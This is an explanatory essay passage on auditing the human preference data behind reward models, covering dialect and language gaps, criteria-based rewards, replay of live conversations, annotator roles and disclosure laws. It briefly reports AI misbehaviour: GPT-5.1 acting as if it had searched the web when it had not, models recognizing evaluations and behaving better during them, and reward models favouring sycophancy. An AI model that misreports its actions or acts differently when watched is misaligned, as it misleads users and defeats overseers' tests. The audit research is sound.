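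An audit therefore needs material from outside the collection. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, which are counting what people judged, withholding a whole source, editing pairs so that they differ in one trait, breaking the results down by group, and comparing them with a random sample of live use.

### Counting what people judged

An auditor can label each comparison by topic, language, source and behavior, and then count the combinations, because separate totals don't show which combinations are missing. A collection may have 5,000 comparisons in Portuguese and 8,000 that involve a refusal, but no refusals in Portuguese. For each behavior, the count should include only mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the behavior and the other doesn't.

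In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) checked the training data of reward models for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They ran a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAL on samples of the public datasets behind 13 reward models. Each model's data averaged between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for texts that people had written in AAL. The answers in RewardBench, a widely used test with 2,985 comparisons, averaged 0.06, so the test had the same gap as the training data and couldn't have exposed it.

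A count covers only the categories the auditor thought of. A table of topics and languages would not have shown differences in dialect, because all of these texts count as English.

### Withholding a whole source

The auditor can next retrain the reward model without one source, such as a vendor or a forum, and test it on that source. The drop in accuracy, compared with a model trained with the source, roughly indicates how the reward model will handle other unfamiliar material. Both models should train on the same number of comparisons. Some of the drop may occur because the sources' judges used different standards, not because the text is unfamiliar, so a single panel should judge a few hundred pairs from every source.

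A benchmark with new prompts serves a similar purpose. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The new prompts explain only part of the drop, because on most of the new test models have to pick the best of four answers instead of two. If its mistakes were independent, a model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 93% of the time would pick it out of four only about 80% of the time.

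Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

### Changing one trait at a time

Edited pairs can show whether a particular trait causes a fault. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 RewardBench comparisons that contained no code and rewrote them in African American Language (AAL), using a program that applied grammar and pronunciation rules AAL speakers had checked. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten comparisons, by 1 to 7 points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234", but it reversed that ranking in the AAL version.

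When the researchers compared each answer with its own translation, all 17 models gave the mainstream version a higher score on average. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, unlike what a reward model normally scores.

The translations also contain odd spellings, such as "deh owner of deh device". When the pronunciation rules' creators had AAL speakers rate the results, they scored only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the spelling rather than the dialect. An auditor could test this by adding the same number of random misspellings to the mainstream version. If accuracy falls just as much, dialect probably isn't the cause.

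Edited pairs show which changes affect a reward model's score, but not whether they should. All 17 models favored answers in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language (AAL). Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Many AAL speakers may therefore prefer answers in mainstream English, and an auditor would have to ask them to find out.

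### Breaking the results down

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and tested 25 models. Language models prompted to act as judges were on average 3% less accurate in the other languages than in English. For reward models that output a score and models trained with DPO, the average drop was more than 8%, and the largest was more than 13%.

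Some gaps between languages and between tasks are larger than these averages show. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 76.2% across the languages but scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Tülu 2, a DPO model, lost 20 points on chat and gained one point on reasoning. A developer who checked only the reasoning scores would have concluded that the model worked equally well in every language.

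Translation explains some of the drop, since a better translation system raised scores by 1 to 3 points. The original labels also have to remain correct after translation. In a sample, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish at first agreed with 80 to 87% of the labels, and with 94 to 98% after the researchers removed bad items and resolved misunderstandings.

A random test includes too few comparisons from small groups to measure accuracy on them precisely. With 40 comparisons, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 comparisons, so the auditor usually has to collect more for each group that matters.

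### Finding the cause of a gap

A gap may come from which comparisons people saw, from the language model underneath the reward model, or from the annotators' tastes. An auditor can test each cause separately:

- Replace some training comparisons with ones from the gap. If accuracy there recovers, better selection could have prevented the fault.
- Train on the same comparisons but start from a different language model. If the gap changes, the original language model contributed to it.
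- Ask other people to judge the same pairs. If they choose differently, the original annotators' standards contributed.

Recovery after adding comparisons doesn't prove that selection started the problem, because enough new judgments can also override a bias from pretraining.

Malik and colleagues varied both the training data and the starting model. The Skywork dataset was especially helpful for safety and for recognizing answers that stay on topic, while the Tulu dataset was better for factual accuracy. Combining them gave the best average for every starting model. In math, the starting model mattered far more than the training data, and reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

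Christian and colleagues also tested the language models underlying the reward models. They calculated the scores implied by the language models' word probabilities and found the same differences in values that they had seen in the finished reward models. A developer could run this check before paying for any comparisons.

| Gap | What researchers varied | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness on provocative prompts, in HH-RLHF | Which prompts each objective applied to | Selection |
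| Safety and factual accuracy, in RewardBench 2 | The training dataset | Selection or labels, which changed together |
| Math, in RewardBench 2 | The starting model | Training before the reward model |
| Achievement versus relationships | The starting model, with identical comparisons | Pretraining |
| Hate speech, in STAR | Who judged the same attacks | Annotators' standards |
| African American Language | The dialect of the test | Not established |
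| Languages other than English | The language of the test | Not established |

Mire and colleagues call the scarcity of AAL in the training data a plausible but partial explanation. They didn't test it directly by retraining a model with more AAL comparisons. Gureja and colleagues found that models do better in languages with more data, but those languages usually have both more pretraining text and more human judgments.

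### Disagreement as an alarm

Some developers use disagreement among several reward models to choose which comparisons people label. That disagreement can also be a sign of blind spots. Reviewing the literature in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) conclude that groups of reward models are more robust than single models but still have exploitable blind spots.

The developer can measure how good the alarm is on comparisons with known labels. In the test of 1,000, the reward model made 68 mistakes: 20 on false claims and 48 elsewhere. If the group's disagreement flags 40 of the 48 but only 2 of the 20, the alarm catches 62% of all mistakes but only 10% of those on false claims. This can easily happen if all the reward models share the same mistake, as in the labeling example.

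A single reward model's confidence has the same weakness, because the model can give two responses very different scores by mistake. RewardBench 2 tests for unjustified confidence with questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model has to score every correct color above every wrong answer and give the correct colors similar scores. A large gap between the scores for "red" and "green" would reflect a preference that no sensible annotator would share.

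Another check compares one reward model's choices on different versions of the same pair of answers. If the model scores the frank answer higher in English and the flattering one higher in Indonesian, at least one choice is probably wrong, even if every other reward model makes the same switch. More accurate reward models aren't always more consistent. Gureja and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B was more accurate on average than Llama 3 70B, but its choices changed more between languages. Some switches are legitimate, because people sometimes prefer a different answer in another language. The check also misses a model that scores flattery higher in every language.

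### Written criteria

If a reward model is built from a written list of criteria, an auditor can read what it rewards. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores an answer on each one, and the reward is a weighted sum:

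$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x,y)$$

Here $s_j$ is the score on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. The researchers estimated the weights from rankings by three language models that had the constitution as a guide. With Gemma as the judge, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. The researchers could see this preference and change the weight, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

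Models then rated the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. Models trained with a penalty on sycophancy changed their ratings much less. The same was true for arguments, although the training had used only poems and math solutions. This test works the same way as an edited pair. A developer could run it on the cover letter by changing only whether the applicant says they are proud of it.

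The list also shows where data is missing. Many of the 329 criteria describe behaviors that rarely or never came up in the experiments, so the researchers used only 89 of them. An auditor can review the other 240 and decide which ones need new prompts.

A behavior that nobody listed still has no score. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training may push a model toward such behaviors if they correlate with high scores. They couldn't tell how often this happens, because they trained on the best answers from a fixed set instead of letting the model search for high scores with reinforcement learning.

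Leaving out a criterion can also keep a reward model from passing on a bias. The researchers added gender stereotypes to the labels for a job recommendation task. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained assistant, but the criteria-based ones mostly didn't. Their criteria covered whether people were treated differently by gender but not which gender benefited, so the reward had little way to favor the stereotype.

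Lists of criteria are less reliable when a model writes a new one for each prompt. In *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model picked the best answer 57.0% of the time on RewardBench 2 without a list and 50.6% of the time with one it had written itself. With lists, a stronger DeepSeek model gained 0.4 points on that test and lost 1.7 on the original RewardBench. The researchers also had a model classify a sample of the Qwen judge's failures, and it attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to misaligned or rigid ones.

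They attribute this to the model writing the list before it sees any answers. For the cover letter, it might list grammar, structure and tone, but probably not "doesn't falsely claim to have looked up the employer", because few people would think of that until they saw an answer make that claim.

Yue and colleagues got better results by having a model develop one reusable set of instructions per subject from 100 labeled cases, which raised the Qwen judge's accuracy to 70.5%. But those cases came from the same benchmark as the test, so some of the gain may come from learning that benchmark's standards. A simpler improvement for an audit is to give human judges a blank field for anything not on the list, and to add a criterion when the same complaint recurs.

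### Tests from live conversations

Invented tests cover only the problems somebody thought to test for, and real conversations contain others. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's launch checks had no test for sycophancy.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI now tests it on a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehavior, and other models count the known kinds. After the release, the researchers repeat the counts on real traffic to check their predictions.

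They applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, partly to see what it would have found before earlier releases. It would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched for something. They knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during that period, so the result is encouraging but rests on one fairly common behavior.

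Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When prompted to identify evaluations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from each set of traditional tests. A model that can recognize a test may behave better during it, so traditional tests can make a model look safer than it is.

Replay has a mixed record of predicting how often misbehavior will occur. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming nothing would change. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of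 their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, such as tools that respond differently.

These experiments tested assistants, but the same conversations can test a reward model. The auditor can have the policy write several answers for each conversation, score them all with the reward model, and ask people to check a random sample for faults. If answers with a fault score higher than other answers to the same message, the reward model is encouraging the fault. The comparison should also include some of the highest-scoring answers, because training will make those more common.

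Later messages in a conversation can reveal faults that an annotator would miss. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had models search for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran it and lost their data. In another, it ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue, though each message would probably have looked fine to someone judging it alone.

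This search finds failures that upset people, but it can miss flattery because users who enjoy it have no reason to get upset. The auditor therefore also needs a random sample. Even a random sample leaves out the conversations missing from OpenAI's training data, such as those from business accounts and users who opt out. Williams and colleagues also left out conversations with attached files.

Outside auditors can replay public conversations instead. With WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent private conversations. That is accurate enough to find common problems, at least in chat.

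### What a clean result means

The earlier calculation for rare behaviors also works in reverse. If an auditor checks $n$ random answers and finds no examples of a fault, the 95% upper limit on its true rate $p$ is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If judges find no instance of a fault in 3,000 answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. An assistant that gives 100 million answers a day could still show the fault up to 100,000 times daily. If the judges notice only 60% of cases, the limit rises to 1 in 600.

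Williams and colleagues handled this well in their audit of GPT-5.4. Before checking the real traffic, they predicted that they would find no new kind of misaligned behavior at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They found none, which is evidence that no such behavior occurs that often, but rarer ones could still exist. At 100 million answers a day, a behavior with a rate of 0.003% would appear in 3,000 answers daily.

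An audit that finds no problems also applies only to the reward model, policy and prompts it tested. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the scores predicted results much less well. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants, while some of the highest-scoring models barely helped because they were built on a different model from the assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. A developer who changes the policy or the prompts therefore has to repeat the audit.

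An auditor of the assistant that reviews cover letters might justifiably conclude that in September it falsely claimed to have checked a source in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to English-speaking users who allowed training on their chats. The auditor could not extend this conclusion to Portuguese, business accounts, or a later version with web search, which would give the assistant new things to claim it had checked.

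## Who decides what is judged, and who can check

Most of the checks in an audit need material that only the developer and its suppliers have, such as the full list of comparisons, the comparisons they discarded and the instructions they gave annotators. These companies also decide what people judge.

### How developers buy judgments

The developer has most of the control. It pays for the judgments, chooses their subjects and runs the models that write the answers. In Lambert's account, the developer and a data vendor then agree on long instructions that set priorities and cover unusual cases. The vendor recruits and manages the annotators. A fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks.

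Vendors have influence because their workforce is limited. They plan staffing weeks or months ahead and give priority to customers with large budgets or famous names. Developers have to book work in high demand, such as math and coding, weeks in advance. A developer who discovers in week four that the collected data has no refusals in Portuguese may therefore be unable to get them before the contract ends. Lambert adds that an inexperienced team can find itself paying for judgments of answers from a model it no longer trusts, because the contract is still running.

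Annotators have some control, but the least of anyone involved. Anthropic's red team chose its own topics, and OpenAI's contractors skipped InstructGPT prompts they found unclear. But annotators follow rules that other people write and, as reviewers on Project Lily complained, keep changing. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. It later released the written instructions, but anyone who reads only those will miss what it decided in the chat.

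Public descriptions of this work tend to be general. For example, Anthropic says in its notice on model training that human reviewers judge several responses to a prompt on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Contracts can also prevent a developer from publishing more. Lambert warns that vendors' default terms often prohibit open release in the fine print, so a developer who wants to share its comparisons should negotiate that right before signing.

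### Three views of what annotators are for

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make clear why an annotator's judgment should count, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

Under the extension view, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They tested how often prospective annotators agreed with them, using a soft cutoff of 75%. Designers who hold this view can overrule an annotator whenever they disagree.

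On the evidence view, annotators know something the designers don't, which may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or what a community finds offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this category because Anthropic mostly let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't screen them for agreement.

On the authority view, a judgment counts because of who made it. A random, representative group acts as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and the developer has a reason to follow the group's decision even if it thinks the decision is wrong. The developer must also consent to this arrangement.

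The right way to select and evaluate annotators depends on their role. Removing those who disagree with the designers makes sense if the annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, but it defeats the purpose of consulting a representative group. Agreement among annotators is a good sign when the question has a factual answer, but a poor measure of quality when the aim is to record how opinions vary.

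Coyne focuses on how to choose annotators, instruct them, check their work and combine their judgments. But if these roles call for different people to answer the questions, they should also call for different people to choose the questions. The examples in the table are Coyne's, and the last column follows from this argument.

| Role | Example | Who should judge | Who should choose the questions |
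|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | People who can reproduce the designers' judgments | The developer |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose correct? | People with relevant expertise | Experts and people who have run into the errors, plus a random sample of use |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | A representative sample of the community | Nobody by hand; a random draw from what people ask |
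| Authority | Should the assistant take a side in a political controversy? | A randomly chosen, representative group | The group itself, or a body independent of the developer |

A developer that wants to teach a model its own judgment can reasonably choose all the questions annotators answer. In practice, though, designers can ask only about cases they have thought of, so annotators need a way to report cases that the instructions don't settle.

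The choice of questions can easily spoil the evidence. A pharmacist who judges only the answers they are given may never see the drug interaction that worries them most. Coyne cites the philosophical argument that often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. This argument supports letting them write prompts at least as much as it supports letting them judge answers. Even a perfectly representative panel can give a misleading measure of a community's views if someone hand-picked the questions.

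A panel needs the most control over what it judges if it is meant to have authority. A panel that ranks answers but can't add a prompt, reject one or ask for a different answer has much less power than one that can, just as a legislature that can vote only on the government's bills has much less power than one that can introduce its own. In the cover letter example, adding enough copies of answer C moved B ahead of A without changing anyone's preferences, so whoever controls the pool can overturn the panel's majority. The panel should therefore choose some of the prompts and approve the method for drawing the rest.

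There are good reasons not to hand everything to a panel. Coyne accepts that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people, and that the extension view keeps responsibility for harm clearly with the developer. He recommends dividing annotation by subject and choosing the annotators' role to suit each one. He also warns against "misattribution", in which a company describes its annotators as independent but keeps control itself. The annotators may then appear to share the blame for a bad decision they never had the power to make.

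### Did the public set the questions?

Two projects show how far companies have gone in sharing the choice. In one, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The sample was chosen to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

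The researchers influenced the list in several ways. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and they wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of which came directly from Anthropic's existing principles. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed proposals such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because changing a list of principles couldn't give the model that ability. This left 275 statements.

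The researchers chose among the remaining statements by sorting participants into two groups based on how they had voted, then multiplying each statement's approval rates in the two groups. A statement with 95% approval in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.67, and one with 86% in both would score 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second would pass. This scoring protects the smaller group from being outvoted. The researchers kept 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing list, so that the two lists would be comparable.

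A language model then used the public's principles to judge pairs of answers. The public had written the criteria but had not chosen the prompts or judged any answers for training. Huang and colleagues trained a second model on Anthropic's principles with the same prompts, so that any difference between the two models would come from the principles. This was sensible for an experiment, but they list the shared prompts as a limitation, since prompts tailored to the public's principles might have produced more relevant pairs. For example, participants wanted answers that adapt to people with disabilities. That principle can affect training only when a prompt leads to two answers that differ in how well they adapt.

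The public's principles still seem to have made a difference. The resulting model showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, especially disability, and did about equally well on language and math.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI chose the prompts, and models wrote all the answers, including three meant to cover different realistic opinions. About 1,000 people in 19 countries then judged the answers. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each and explaining their choices. They could also write their own criteria for good answers.

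OpenAI compared the rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement figure depends on the mix of prompts, which OpenAI chose without input from participants. OpenAI lists this selection among the limitations. Suppose agreement was 50% on those contested subjects and 90% on everything else. If contested subjects made up a quarter of the prompts, overall agreement would be 80%. If they made up half, it would be 70%, and if they made up a twentieth, 88%.

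Participants also didn't decide how their rankings were used. OpenAI turned the rankings into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check with participants that the proposals matched what they meant. One reason for OpenAI to keep the final decision was that participants judged single conversations and had no chance to consider, for instance, whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. But in Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence and had no authority. OpenAI was open about this and released the data.

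Some projects let people write the questions. Visitors to compar:IA type their own prompts, and the annotators for Community Alignment wrote some of theirs. Neither project gives those people control over how a company uses the results.

### What developers must disclose

As of December 2026, the main disclosure laws in the EU and California don't require developers to tell the public how they chose the comparisons that people judge.

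Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) makes clear that this includes data used for alignment and fine-tuning. Comparisons are therefore covered in principle, but the template asks for very little about them:

- Data labeled by people on the company's behalf goes under "other sources", where a narrative description is enough.
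- For data from users, the company states whether it used any and describes the services that collected it.
- For AI feedback, the company names or describes the models that produced it.
- A public dataset has to be listed by name only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training.

The last rule excludes nearly every set of comparisons. If a company trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each contain 1 billion, so a dataset that shaped the whole reward model could be 300 times smaller than the threshold for being named. Size is a reasonable measure for a copyright holder who wants to know whose work a company copied, but a poor measure of how much the data affects a model's behavior.

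The template also doesn't require companies to disclose the exact mix of sources. The Commission says it wanted to protect trade secrets, including the precise way companies curate their data. But an earlier proposal, Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024), asked for sampling methods, the criteria for recruiting crowd workers and the task those workers were given.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a summary written using the template. In the section for human-labeled data, OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on many tasks, and gives the example of professionals who produced data about real office work. The section doesn't mention comparisons, annotators or how prompts were selected.

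Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab grade public summaries of AI models' training content in *GPAI Training Transparency*, using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By early December 2026 they had found 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but for which they could find none.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
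|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

According to AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's summary names only one dataset, Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and doesn't list the services that supplied user data. These grades measure how well a company answers the template's questions, so even an A+ doesn't mean outsiders can learn how the company sampled comparisons.

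Regulators can see more than the public. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, companies fill in a model documentation form describing how they obtained and selected their data, including how they had it annotated. They keep the form and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. The Office could use the form to ask about comparisons. It gained enforcement powers in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AIAL reports that the Office is investigating compliance with the public summaries.

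California's AB 2013 comes closer to the subject in one respect, because it requires developers to publish the types of labels in any labeled dataset. The text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* lists this among twelve things they must publish. A developer could meet this requirement with the words "preference rankings". The law requires only a "high-level summary", a term it doesn't define, as Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out.

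OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has five short paragraphs. It states that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate some of the data, but does not identify any types of labels. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's filing as more structured and expects other developers to model their filings on these two. Mondaq notes that the law sets no specific penalty and that xAI has challenged its constitutionality in court.

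### Outside assessors

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper and colleagues proposed that developers disclose the missing information: how they selected the examples people judged, how they chose and trained those people, and how they checked the quality of the feedback.

An assessor inside the company could examine these things without publishing the data. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI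 can redact confidential information and request delays.

These arrangements are an improvement on published summaries, but they depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic decides whom to admit and how much access to give, and it gives its other evaluators less than it gives METR. At OpenAI, each assessor works within a scope agreed with the company. An assessor who agreed to study deception might have no right to inspect the comparisons that trained the reward model, so anyone who wants sampling checked should get that written into the scope.

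### Objections to disclosure

Privacy is the strongest objection to publishing comparisons. Prompts from real conversations can identify people even after filtering, and annotators may not want strangers to read their judgments. A developer can avoid most of this risk by publishing only the number of comparisons from each source, language and topic, and how many different people judged them. Some counts would still reveal too much, such as a count of three people in one town who asked about a rare disease, so the developer should merge small categories.

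Distributions also reveal less to competitors, who could train on published comparisons but not on a table of percentages. A sudden rise in comparisons about tax returns may still reveal a future product, but publishing the table six months after release would prevent most such leaks. An assessor could see the current version in confidence.

Preventing developers from gaming their disclosures is harder. A developer can publish only flattering comparisons, or report percentages for categories defined to hide gaps. For example, a high percentage for "European languages" can hide the absence of any Portuguese. The assessor should therefore be able to choose the categories and draw a random sample from the full list, including discarded comparisons. The developer should commit to the list before the draw, for instance by giving the assessor a cryptographic fingerprint that would no longer match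 the list if anyone changed an entry.

Such a sample can be small. If the developer's description is wrong for 2% of comparisons, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one error ($1 - 0.98^{150}$). Even if an expert charged $100 to check each comparison, the total would be $15,000, or 3% of Lambert's $500,000 contract. Most of the other information already exists when the developer draws and assigns the comparisons, but reconstructing it a year later is expensive if the team has changed and nobody remembers why a filter removed 900 comparisons.

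### A one-page sampling record

A team can avoid that work by keeping a record from the start. Reward Reports are a precedent. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* describes them as a format for documenting the human side of reward and feedback systems that change over time. A sampling record likewise needs a new version whenever the policy, the instructions or the sources change.

The example below is for an imaginary collection of 40,000 comparisons for the assistant that reviews cover letters.

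| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Reward model 3, for training the assistant from January 2027; not for agent tasks |
| Person responsible | Head of the reward model team; the policy team may propose changes |
| Prompts | 60% from users who allow training, 30% written by contractors, 10% from a red team; no business accounts |
| Who chose the prompts | Developer 85%, a panel of job seekers and recruiters 15% |
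| Answers | 70% from the current policy, 20% from the same model told to vary its feedback, 10% edited |
| Pairing | Two answers at a time; 15% of pairs drawn at random before any filter, the rest chosen by disagreement among four reward models |
| Judges | 400 people recruited by a vendor; 120 of them also wrote prompts, and 10% of comparisons went to a randomly assigned judge |
| Role of the judges | Evidence on factual errors; extension of the developer's judgment on tone |
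| Instructions | Version 4, with a log of questions answered in chat |
| Removed | 3,000 of 43,000: 2,100 for careless work, and 900 split votes moved to a separate file |
| Weights | Red-team comparisons count half; all others count equally |
| Contrasts | Frank against flattering: 6,200. False claim of checking against honest: 310. Refusal against help, in Portuguese: 0 |
| Known gaps | Portuguese refusals, with 500 ordered for February; users over 65; letters with attachments |
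| Outside access | Assessor may sample all 43,000; shares by source, topic and language published in July 2027 |
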